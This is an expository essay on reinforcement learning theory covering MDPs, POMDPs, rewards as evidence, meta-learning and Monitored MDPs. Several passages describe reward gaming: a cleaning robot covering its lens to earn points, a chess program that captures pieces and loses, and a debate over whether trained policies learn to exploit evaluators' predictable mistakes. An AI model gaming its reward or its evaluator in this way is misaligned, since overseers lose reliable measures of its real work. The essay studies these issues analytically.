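# Observations and rewards in Markov decision processes: whether the two can be separated in real environments

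## States, observations and rewards in a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn how to act from the consequences of their actions. An agent (a program, a robot, in some models an animal) chooses an action, its environment changes, and the agent receives information about the new situation and a number, called the reward, that scores what has just happened. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The usual mathematical model of this exchange is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), proposes that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals: the agent's actions, the states on which it bases them, and the rewards that define its goal.

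A Markov decision process treats information and reward as separate, but real environments do not always separate them. Someone who burns their hand on a stove learns from the pain that the stove is hot, and the same pain is a punishment for touching it. A language model that grades its own answers has no outside source of reward. How far the separation holds depends on exactly what a Markov decision process assumes, so the definitions come first.

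### The Markov decision process

Take a robot that has to keep one room clean. At every step the room is either clean or dirty, and the robot can either wait or sweep. To turn this into an MDP, a modeller has to write down five things (the numbers are only illustrative):

- The set of states, S. Here there are two, clean and dirty.
- The set of actions, A: wait and sweep.
- The transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. Say that sweeping always leaves the room clean, that a dirty room stays dirty until the robot sweeps it, and that a clean room turns dirty with probability 0.1 while the robot waits.
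- The reward function, R(s, a), a rule that assigns a number to each action in each state. The robot gets 1 point for a step that starts in a clean room and 0 for one that starts in a dirty room, and sweeping costs half a point in either case.
- The discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Here it is 0.9.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, list only the first four and introduce the discount factor with the agent's objective. Ahilan (2023), in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, includes all five in the definition, but the difference matters little.

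In ordinary use, the word "reward" can mean either a rule or a number. The reward function is the rule. The reward signal is the single number that the robot receives at a given step, if it receives anything. The evaluator is whatever computes that number, which may be a program, a person, a body or the agent itself.

The model is named after the Markov property, which holds when the past does not help predict the next state and reward once the present state and action are known. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, not on the world. For example, if dirt always appears exactly ten steps after the last sweep, the state "clean" does not contain enough information to predict what comes next, so the property fails. Adding a count of the steps since the last sweep restores it. A modeller can often restore the property by adding information to the state in this way, but this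 increases the number of states.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the policy in the light of rewards. Both serve the return, which is the sum of rewards from some point on, with the later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that got 1 point at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discount factor can also be read as the probability that the run continues after each step. The robot's expected total would be the same if its rewards were not discounted but the run had a one in ten chance of ending after every step. Using a single sum of this kind to represent a goal relies on a conjecture that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which is that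 everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives.

The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Values obey the Bellman equation, where a is the action that the policy picks in s:

v(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

In words, a state is worth the reward expected now plus the discounted average worth of the states that may come next, each weighted by its probability. There is one such equation for every state, and together they have exactly one solution. For the policy of sweeping when the room is dirty and waiting when it is clean, they read:

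v(clean) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 v(clean) + 0.1 v(dirty)]

v(dirty) = −0.5 + 0.9 v(clean)

The solution gives values of about 8.76 for the clean room and 7.39 for the dirty one, and no other policy achieves higher values. The dirty room's value is nearly as high as the clean room's, despite its negative immediate reward, because one sweep cleans it. A robot that never swept would have an expected return of 5.26 starting from a clean room and 0 from a dirty one.

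### A camera that is right 80% of the time

So far, the robot has always known the state of the room. Suppose instead that it sees the room through a camera that is right 80% of the time, so an image shows dirt with probability 0.8 if the room is dirty and 0.2 if it is clean. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this case. It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function of the MDP and adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after a given action and resulting state. The aim is still to maximize expected return.

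The simplest response is to act on the latest observation and ignore earlier ones. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot lost in an office building, and note that under this approach it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. A cleaning robot that sweeps whenever the latest image shows dirt will sweep a clean room one time in five and fail to sweep a dirty one just as often. These errors lower its expected return, starting in a clean room, from 8.76 to 7.95.

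To do better, the agent has to remember. In an MDP the current state is enough to choose the best action, whereas in a POMDP the best policy typically depends on the entire history, as *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) observes. Kaelbling and colleagues compress the history into a belief state, the agent's probability distribution over the states it might be in. The history they use includes actions and observations but not rewards.

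A more general model leaves out the state. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is a pair made of an observation and a reward. For the cleaning robot, one percept might be an image showing dirt, paired with a reward of 1. The history lists all actions and percepts so far, and a policy maps histories to probabilities over actions. The environment produces percepts with certain probabilities in response to actions. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses the same pair and notes that the definition covers both MDPs and POMDPs. Without a Markov state, the agent in general has no shorter summary of its past than the full history.

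### Three places for the reward

Kaelbling and colleagues define the reward in an MDP as a function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. This function is part of the problem description, so anyone who has the description can look up the rewards without needing to be sent them.

Sutton and Barto prefer to write the whole dynamics as one function, p(s′, r | s, a), the joint probability of the next state and the next reward, which makes the reward a random signal. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, also draws the reward in a POMDP from a probability distribution that depends on the state and action. Averaging turns such a signal back into R(s, a), but loses the individual rewards and their relation to the next state. Suppose that an evaluator looks at the room at the end of each step and gives 1 point if it is clean. A robot that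 waits in a clean room then gets 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. R(clean, wait) is 0.9, a number that the robot never receives. The joint probability keeps both possible rewards and shows that the 1 always comes with a clean room and the 0 with a dirty one. Sutton and Barto changed their notation between editions partly for this reason. They write that expected rewards are sufficient for dynamic programming, which computes a policy from a known model, but not for reinforcement learning, where the agent has to work from the rewards it actually receives.

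In the history-based model, each percept consists of an observation and a reward, and the policy may use the reward like any other input. Ahilan's otherwise conventional account also includes rewards in the agent's history, along with observations and actions.

The choice among these definitions of reward has practical consequences. A reward function can exist only in the designer's description of the problem. A random reward signal has to be generated at each step, though it might go only to the learning rule and never to the policy. If each percept consists of an observation and a reward, the agent can base its actions on the reward.

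### Five assumptions

The familiar picture of reward as a signal of its own, sent to the agent from outside, contains more than any of these definitions. It comes apart into five assumptions:

1. Observations inform and rewards evaluate, and neither does the other's work.
2. The reward arrives at every step.
3. Something outside the agent computes it.
4. It depends only on the environment's state and the agent's action, and not on the agent's needs, beliefs or memory.
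5. The agent can affect it only by doing the task better or worse.

A cleaning robot that met all five conditions would get images from the camera and rewards from a source such as a dirt detector under the floor. The detector would send one number per step, its readings would be unrelated to the robot's battery, and the robot could not access it.

Of the five, only the dependence on state and action is part of the formal definition. The reward function takes a state and an action as its inputs, and the Markov property rules out any further influence from the past. This restriction is weaker than it looks, because the modeller decides what goes into the state. Sutton and Barto allow states that draw on memory of past sensations, and even states that are entirely mental, such as having just been surprised. One of their textbook examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its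 state is just the charge level of its own battery, high or low, and it gets a reward of −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The robot's need for charge is therefore part of the "environment's" state, which the definition permits. The definition requires the reward to depend on nothing outside the state, but excluding needs or memories from the state is only a convention. History-based models relax even the formal requirement. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) defines the reward function over the whole history of observations and actions, so a reward can depend on anything the agent has done or seen.

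It is also a convention that the agent can affect its reward only through the task. Actions are inputs to the function R and cannot change it, but an MDP does not define "the task" separately from whatever brings a high return. The assumption has content only when we compare the intended reward, the score that the designer means to give, with the received reward, the score that reaches the agent or its learning rule. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They warn more generally that agents can find unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward. If the cleaning robot's points came from its own camera instead of the floor detector, and a covered lens registered as a spotless room, the robot could earn as many points by covering the lens as by cleaning. An MDP can describe this,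 with "cover the lens" as one more action.

The source of the reward is also a matter of convention. An MDP consists of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. It does not include the agent, so the reward function is outside the agent in a weak sense. Sutton and Barto go further and count the reward computation as external even when it happens inside the agent's body. Other definitions leave the source open. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* allows the reward to come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the agent has reached a goal. *Darwin Mobile Agent* explicitly makes no assumption about whether it comes from the environment or the agent. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) and *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) define an environment by actions and observations alone, so the reward has to be added separately.

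*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers another arrangement, in which a designer sets goals for a separate learning agent. The designer has their own stream of observations, and the reward is a function of that stream. For example, a householder might walk through the room and score the cleaning by eye. This reward comes from outside the agent, but it may depend on things the agent's camera never shows.

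A POMDP has separate functions for observations, which inform the agent, and rewards, which evaluate its behaviour. Both functions depend on the same hidden state, and the definition allows a reward to carry information and an observation to contain the reward. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* defines the reward as a function of the observation. Sutton and Barto do the same when they discuss partial observability, and they say that this loses no generality because the reward can be one component of the observation.

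Adding the reward to the observation gives the agent more information about the hidden state, which may make the problem easier than the one the modeller set out to solve. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, argue that an agent that observes its rewards can base its behaviour on them and use them to infer the hidden state, which the rules for solving a POMDP do not generally allow. Models with visible rewards therefore cannot represent every control task that a POMDP can.

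R(s, a) has a value for every state and action, so in the model a reward exists at every step, but that doesn't mean the agent receives it. In Sutton and Barto's account the agent does receive a reward at every step, though it may carry little information. Their can-collecting robot gets zero on most steps, and a chess program gets zero until the game ends. Even a zero is informative, because it distinguishes a step that earned nothing from one that nobody scored.

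In POMDP planning, the agent doesn't need to receive rewards. The planning algorithm uses the complete model, including the reward function, to compute a policy that maps the agent's past actions and observations to its next action. In the scheme of Kaelbling and colleagues, the component that updates the belief state takes in the last action, the current observation and the previous belief, but no reward. The cleaning robot could leave the factory with a finished policy and keep the room as clean as its camera allows without ever receiving a reward. Baisero and Amato consider this the normal situation. They see reward as a way to rank behaviours by how well they solve a task, not as a feature of the environment like states and observations, and they say it is often available while the agent trains but absent once it is deployed.

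Control engineering has long made the same assumption. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes With Reward Information*, Cao and Guo cite the classical problem of controlling a linear system under random noise, where the engineer knows the reward function but is not assumed to observe the reward's current value. They call a known reward function with unobserved rewards the standard formulation for most analytical approaches to POMDPs. In a fully observed MDP with deterministic rewards, whether the reward is observed would hardly matter, because an agent that sees the state and knows the reward function can compute the reward. When the state is hidden, the agent can no longer do this, so receiving the reward tells it something that its other observations may have missed.

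## What the reward signal tells the agent

The first of the five assumptions is that observations only provide information and rewards only evaluate. The part about rewards fails as soon as an agent that cannot see the state receives them, because rewards that depend on the state are evidence about it. The cleaning robot example shows how strong that evidence can be.

### The belief update with and without rewards

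An agent in a POMDP updates its belief in two steps. First it predicts where its last action has led, using the transition probabilities. Then it weights each possible state by how probable the new observation is in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For an action a and an observation z, this gives

b′(s′) = O(a, s′, z) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(z | a, b)

where the sum runs over the old states s, O is the observation function and the denominator is the total probability of seeing z.

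Suppose the prediction step leaves the robot with a belief of 0.5 that the room is clean, and then the camera, which is right 80% of the time, sends an image without dirt. The new belief is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now let the robot receive a reward as well. An evaluator inspects the room at the end of the step, but not very carefully. It gives 1 point with probability 0.9 if the room is clean and with probability 0.3 if it is dirty, and otherwise gives 0. If the evaluator's mistakes have nothing to do with the camera's once the state is fixed, the reward simply adds another factor:

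b′(s′) ∝ O(a, s′, z) Σ P(r | s, a, s′) T(s, a, s′) b(s)

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be rescaled to sum to 1.) A reward of 1 raises the belief from 0.8 to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or about 0.92. A reward of 0 lowers it to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14), or about 0.36, which gives a robot that would have left the room alone a reason to sweep it.

A reward of 0 outweighs the clean-looking image because it is stronger evidence. It is seven times as likely in a dirty room as in a clean one, while the image is four times as likely in a clean room as in a dirty one. A reward of 1 is the weakest evidence of the three, at three times as likely in a clean room as in a dirty one. On average, the reward reduces the robot's uncertainty. Measured as entropy, which for two states ranges from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (both states equally likely), the uncertainty falls from 0.72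 to an expected 0.51. After a reward of 0, however, it rises to 0.95, because the image favors a clean room and the reward favors a dirty one.

All of this depends on the evaluator observing the room separately from the robot. If it scored the same image that the robot receives, the reward would add no information and the belief should stay at 0.8. A robot that treated the score as independent evidence of the same quality as the image would count the image twice and raise its belief to 0.94.

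Textbook treatments mostly leave out the extra factor. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* builds the agent's history from actions and observations alone. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) defends this by arguing, as Sutton and Barto do, that the reward can always be part of the observation. This is formally correct, but it concedes that the reward can inform the agent, since otherwise nothing would be lost by leaving it out of the observation.

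### Planning with rewards as evidence

Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argued that rewards can help identify the hidden state, and reported faster planning and better policies. Izadi's doctoral thesis, *On Knowledge Representation and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2007), describes the method at greater length. The method uses the update above, including the assumption that rewards and observations are independent given the old state, the action and the new state. In the test problems, the reward is a fixed function of these three, so P(r | s, a, s′) is always 1 or 0, and a single reward can rule out some states completely.

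Izadi chose five small problems from the POMDP literature. In three of them (network, coffee and line4-2goals), rewards carry information that the observations lack. In the 4×4 grid, the rewards duplicate the observations, and in shuttle they add information only for certain actions. The first test tracked the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, over 100 steps of random behaviour. Entropy fell considerably in the first three problems and hardly changed in the other two.

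The second test used two planners to compare policies. The witness algorithm computes an exact solution. Point-based value iteration saves time by computing values for only a sample of belief states.

| Problem | States | Observations | Exact value, without / with rewards | Approximate planner's return, without / with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 7 | 2 | 293.2 / 340.2 | 240.6 / 352.9 |
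| Coffee | 32 | 3 | unfinished / 0.00 | −1.92 / −0.97 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 5 | unfinished / unfinished | 32.95 / 32.96 |
| 4×4 grid | 16 | 2 | 1.209 / 1.209 | 3.73 / 3.75 |
| Line4-2goals | 4 | 1 | 0.466 / 0.466 | 1.24 / 0.48 |

Using rewards as evidence improved the policy most clearly on the network problem, by 16% with the exact planner and 47% with the approximate one. On the coffee problem, it mainly made planning faster. The exact planner failed to finish in five hours without rewards but finished almost at once with them, and for ten-step plans the time fell by a factor of about 450. Using rewards can also slow planning, because the planner has to prepare for every combination of observation and reward. The approximate planner took about thirty times as long on the network problem, and the exact planner took longer to reach the same value on the grid problem.

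Two of the results look wrong. On line4-2goals, the approximate planner's return drops from 1.24 to 0.48, although the best achievable value, computed by the exact planner, is 0.466 with or without the reward signal. When Baisero and Amato later ran this problem, optimal and random policies both scored 0.4, so the 1.24 is probably an artefact, and so is the drop. The exact planner's ten-step value for shuttle also falls, from 11.97 to 11.24. Izadi attributes differences like this to the changed set of beliefs, but an agent can always ignore a signal, so an exact planner should never lose value by receiving one. I therefore think the thesis is good evidence that rewards can help a lot in some problems, but not that they ever hurt the policy itself.

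### When the observations leave out the reward

The other half of the assumption, that observations do not tell the agent what is rewarded, is more plausible. An agent can know everything about its future observations and still not know what it will be rewarded for.

Predictive state representations (PSRs) demonstrate this most clearly. A PSR describes the present situation with a list of predictions instead of hidden states. Each prediction is about a test, which is a sequence of actions and observations such as "wait, see dirt, sweep, see no dirt". The prediction gives the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. In the usual linear version, a small set of core tests is enough, because the probability of any other test is a weighted sum of theirs. Because a PSR refers only to things the agent can record, it should be easier to learn from data than a model with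 hidden states.

If the cleaning robot's camera breaks and sends the same grey frame whatever the room looks like, every test that predicts grey frames has probability 1, so the predictive state never changes. But if the room starts clean and the robot only waits, its belief that the room is still clean falls to 0.9ⁿ after n steps, and the expected reward falls with it. A function of the constant predictive state can't reproduce that decline. Baisero and Amato use a case of this kind, with many states and a single possible observation, to prove that some POMDP reward functions have no equivalent in a PSR, linear or otherwise.

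For linear PSRs, they also give an exact condition. Let U be a table with one row for each hidden state and one column for each core test, containing each test's probability from each state. Let R be the table of rewards by state and action. The PSR can express the rewards exactly if and only if R = UW for some table of weights W. So if every test has the same probability from two states, their rows in U are identical, and the PSR must assign them the same reward.

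The paper's main example is an agent that carries loads along a corridor of five cells. It earns 1 point for loading at one end when it is empty, and 1 point for unloading at the other end when it is full. It can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between, but not whether it is carrying anything. Five positions, each with or without a load, make ten states. Since the load never affects what the agent will see, the PSR needs only five core tests and merges the loaded and unloaded versions of each position. The closest rewards it can express are half a point at either end, loaded or not. The best plan under those rewards is to walk to one end and stay there. An agent following this plan on the real task earned an average return of 0.6, against 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for random movement.

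The condition failed in 8 of the 63 problems that Baisero and Amato examined, most of them from a standard repository, so the defect is not rare. They could solve six of the eight, and in five of those the PSR's policy did worse than the optimal one. In the sixth, line4-2goals, the choice of policy made no difference.

One fix is to treat the reward as part of the observation, so that the tests predict rewards too. Izadi does this for PSRs and notes that the model may then compress the state space less. The agent must also receive its rewards while it acts, and Baisero and Amato object to this change to the problem. Their reward-predictive state representation updates its predictions from the agent's actions and observations alone. It adds a final action to each test and records the test's probability multiplied by the reward expected for that action afterwards. If the final action is a dummy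 that would earn 1 in every state, this product equals the test's probability, so one list can hold predictions of both observations and rewards. In the six problems that Baisero and Amato solved, the resulting policies scored the same as the optimal POMDP policies, apart from small sampling differences.

### The policy and the learning rule

In the belief update, the reward goes to the part of the agent that chooses actions. Much of reinforcement learning sends it somewhere else. Policy-gradient methods, a family that includes REINFORCE and PPO, adjust the weights of a policy so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. In its simplest form the rule is

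θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | o)

where θ stands for the policy's weights, α is a small step size, π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took after observation o, and G is the return that followed. The gradient ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction in which the weights have to move to make that action more likely. G sets the size of the move but is not an input to π. A cleaning robot with such a policy, shown the same image twice, will sweep with the same probability whether the previous step earned 1 or 0. The difference shows only once the learning rule has changed the weights.

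The same number therefore has quite different effects in the belief update and the learning rule. A reward of 0 was the strongest evidence the robot got in the belief update, but in the rule above, a return of 0 multiplies the gradient by zero and changes nothing. Practical versions of the rule subtract a baseline, such as the return expected in that situation, so that a return below the baseline makes the action less likely. The learning rule does store information from rewards in the weights, but this information is about which actions tend to produce high returns, not whether the room is dirty now.

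Some agents use the reward both as a training signal and as evidence about the task. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next, on many different tasks. At each step the network received the new state, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marked the end of an episode. Its hidden state carried over between episodes of the same task and was reset when the task changed. TRPO, an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm, adjusted the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. Doing well required identifying the task early, so training pushed the network towards using the rewards as evidence. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning because one learning process produces another. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the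 weight changes as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation.

The simplest tasks in the experiment were bandit problems. The agent has a set number of pulls on a row of slot machines, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed, unknown probability. The agent observes nothing else, so the reward is its only evidence. Duan and colleagues drew the payout probabilities at random for each problem, so a policy without access to its rewards could expect only half a point per pull. With ten machines and 100 pulls, random choice earned 49.9 on average. The trained network earned 83.5, slightly more than the 82.8 of the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the index's 463.7. The same network matched the index when the researchers trained it to imitate the Gittins choices, so the weakness lay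 in the slow outer algorithm and not in what the network could represent.

Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in randomly generated MDPs with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes the network collected 156.2 points, against 150.2 for the best standard algorithm. Over a hundred episodes the best standard algorithm collected more, 1,973.9 against 1,913.7. They suggest that ten episodes are too few to estimate how such an MDP works, and that the network had learned to stop exploring sooner than the standard algorithms did.

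A network of this kind keeps learning from rewards after its weights are fixed, so it loses its evidence about the task if nobody supplies rewards after training. An ordinary policy-gradient agent with fixed weights would behave the same with or without rewards.

### Whether a policy comes to aim at reward

If the policy never receives the reward, it may not be trying to maximise it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in general it is not. The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Many people expect sufficiently capable agents to be reward optimizers because training selects for high reward. Turner thinks this confuses the criterion that shapes a policy with the aim the policy ends up with.

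Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is mostly processing trash, bins and its own movements, so the update strengthens the computations for recognising trash and carrying it to the bin. If no computations about the button influenced the robot's choices, there were none for the update to strengthen. The robot may later learn how the button works, including that a press would reinforce whatever led to it, but according to Turner this knowledge gives it no motive to press. It might even give the robot a reason not to, since an agent that aims at clean floors could foresee that pressing the button would change its aims and leave the trash on the floor.

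Turner points out that selection favours everything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness without producing people who care about fitness above all. Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. An agent in the real world can't do that, and it would soon destroy itself if it tried every available action.

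Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the main objection in a comment on the essay. He agrees that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything. But he argues that if an agent understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour reward-seeking policies. He also finds the evolutionary analogy not very convincing, because human brains do a great deal besides seek reward.

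The disagreement depends on how often the reward differs from success at the task during training. Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration could lead an agent to aim at the task instead of the reward, unless the two matched perfectly in practice. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that an agent might learn to aim at the task early, while the two still match, and then avoid the experiences that would change this aim. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible if small mismatches are always present. When people provide the rewards, he argued, an agent can almost always earn slightly more by working out which action will get the highest rating. Byrnes agreed that this matters, other things being equal, but noted that training has other biases, such as regularization, which penalises some solutions and could favour a policy with slightly lower reward.

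I think the objection seriously weakens the prediction but has little effect on the distinction behind it. Turner is right that "training selects for reward" does not by itself imply "the trained policy aims at reward". But the trash example works because the button plays no part in the robot's choices during training. When the evaluator makes regular mistakes that the agent can predict, computations about the evaluator do affect the score, and the learning rule strengthens those computations by the same mechanism Turner describes.

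In a note added in 2023, Turner says that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning in a model of the environment. The essay itself makes exceptions for value iteration, which computes the worth of every state from the rewards and then picks the best actions, and for AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to maximise its reward. POMDP planners like Izadi's belong with these exceptions, since they choose actions by calculating expected reward. Turner expects the main lessons to carry over to some agents that plan in a learned model, but is less confident about the details. Turner also leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

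The 2023 note technically covers the network of Duan and colleagues, because TRPO is a policy-gradient method, but the argument hardly fits this network. The policy receives the reward at every step and has to respond to it to do well. In a bandit problem, the network doesn't even have a separate task to pursue instead of reward. If learning strengthens the computations that lead to reward, some of those computations in this network are about reward from the start.

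## Learning when the reward is not shown

The second assumption is that the reward arrives at every step. In a simulator it does, because the researchers who programmed the environment could also program the reward. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) asks where the reward would come from in an environment that nobody has programmed to supply one, such as the real world.

Even in games, the code depends heavily on human judgement. The Go program AlphaGo got 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other step, but a computer can apply this only after someone has chosen an exact rule for scoring the final board. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent was rewarded with a weighted sum of signals picked by experts on the game, and it learned about ten times more slowly when rewarded only for winning and losing. Sony's racing agent, rewarded for progress along the track, learned to follow a fast opponent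 rather than risk a collision, so the researchers added a reward for overtaking. Mathewson concludes that rewards come from people and will continue to, whether through code, demonstrations, rankings or direct feedback. But people are not always watching, so a reward that depends on them will be missing at many steps.

### The environment and the monitor

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) proposes a model for missing rewards. Its example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody reprimands the robot, but the spill is as bad as if the owner were home. An ordinary MDP handles this awkwardly. If the owner is to penalise the wet floor later, the state has to keep track of old spills, and if the floor dries first, the penalty never comes.

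A Monitored MDP separates the reward that a step earns from what the agent finds out about it. It consists of an environment, which is an ordinary MDP, and a monitor, which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of its own. One step runs as follows:

1. The agent sees the state of the environment and the state of the monitor, and chooses an action for each.
2. The environment generates a reward, which depends only on the environment's own state and action.
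3. The monitor converts this reward into a reading, depending on the monitor's state and action. The reading is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable".
4. The monitor generates a reward of its own, often a cost, which the agent always sees.
5. Both states change. The monitor's next state can depend on what the agent did in the environment, for example whether it walked out of a sensor's range.

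The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, including those it never sees. The environment's reward is the intended reward, and the monitor's reading is the received reward. Because the monitor does not affect the environment's reward, the robot gains nothing by spilling water only where the owner will not notice.

Unlike an agent in a POMDP, the agent here knows the state and lacks only the reward. Parisi and colleagues show that treating an unseen reward (⊥) as 0 can lead the agent to choose the wrong route. In their example, the agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and 2 in the other. A round trip between B and C gives −1 and 1, which makes it the best available. The agent can ask for monitoring at any step without a penalty. If it counts ⊥ as 0, it will travel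 between A and B and ask for monitoring only in the direction that gives 2, so it will appear to gain 2 per round trip while losing 8.

### Why an optimist takes the small coin

Missing rewards also affect how an agent should explore. In a standard approach called optimism, the agent starts with high estimates for everything it has not tried and always chooses the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than estimated, the estimate falls and the agent tries something else.

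*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor where this fails. The leftmost cell holds a small coin and the rightmost cell a large one, and the agent starts next to the small coin. A button turns monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but loses 1 point per step. While it is off, the agent still earns the coins' rewards but sees ⊥ instead of their values. If later rewards are not discounted too heavily, the best policy is to collect the large coin with monitoring off.

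An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins. It takes the small one because it is closer, and observes ⊥. This doesn't contradict its estimate, so it keeps taking the small coin. Pressing the button would correct the mistake, but the agent calculates that pressing it would lose points and gain nothing, because its estimate for the small coin is already as high as possible.

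The optimist fails even when the visible rewards are informative. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The optimist still goes left, because taking the small coin ends the penalties sooner.

### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

Some Monitored MDPs cannot be solved by any agent. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, classify them by the reward functions that the agent could never tell apart, however long it explored. A problem is solvable if some policy is optimal for all of these reward functions, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, where every policy is optimal for at least one of them, the problem is hopeless. A monitor that always returns ⊥ makes a problem hopeless, because the agent never gets data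 showing that one policy is better than another.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Parisi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach any combination of environment and monitor states from any other. Each reward in the environment must be visible under some state and action of the monitor. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it shows either the correct reward or ⊥.

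In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring every reward to be visible somewhere is too strict for practice, since sensors have limited range and supervisors may never work evenings. When some rewards are permanently hidden, the researchers seek a minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy assuming that each of those rewards has the lowest possible value. In their example, an agent chooses between gold bars, a snake and an action whose result it can never see. The minimax-optimal agent takes the gold, even if the hidden result is a treasure chest worth more.

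### What the algorithms learned

Parisi and colleagues first compared five versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. The agent had to cross a 3×3 grid to a goal worth 1 point. In the "simple" problem, it could give up 0.2 points to see the reward for a step. The "penalty" problem added cells where the agent lost 10 points. In the "button" problem, the agent had to press a button in the grid to turn monitoring on or off, and it lost 0.2 points for each step with monitoring on. The table shows whether each version had learned the optimal policy after 10,000 steps; the outcome was the same in all 100 runs.

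| Treatment of an unobservable reward | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | no | no | no |
| Skip the update | no | no | no |
| Learn environment and monitor values separately, maximise their sum | yes | yes | no |
| Learn them separately, maximise the environment value first | yes | yes | no |
| Replace it with the average reward seen for that state and action | yes | yes | yes |

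The agent that treated a hidden reward (⊥) as 0 walked over the penalty cells while monitoring was off. The agent that skipped updates when the reward was hidden learned only from monitored steps, so it kept using monitoring, which reduced its reward. In the button problem, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

Separate values for the environment and the monitor work until the two conflict. In one corner of the button grid, the environment values were higher for the safe path, while the monitor values were higher for a shortcut across the penalty cells, which would end the monitor's negative rewards sooner. Neither route had the highest combined value, and the agent walked into a wall. When the environment values had priority, the agent never made the detour to switch monitoring off, because it did not increase the environment's reward.

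The agent that filled in the average had in effect learned a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action. These predictions do not depend on the monitor's state, so a penalty seen once with monitoring on also affects the predictions used with monitoring off. The agent still learned more slowly than a comparison agent that always saw the rewards, which learned up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

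A reward model doesn't help the optimistic agent in the corridor, because the agent has to see rewards before it can train the model. The exploration method of Parisi and colleagues therefore ignores rewards when it explores. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and picks the least-tried pair as its goal. If the logarithm of the elapsed time, divided by the count for that pair, exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action it thinks best. To learn how to reach its goals, it trains a separate value function for every pair, with a reward of 1 for reaching the pair and 0 for anything else. The agent can compute this reward itself, so it can learn these value functions even when the monitor hides the environment's reward.

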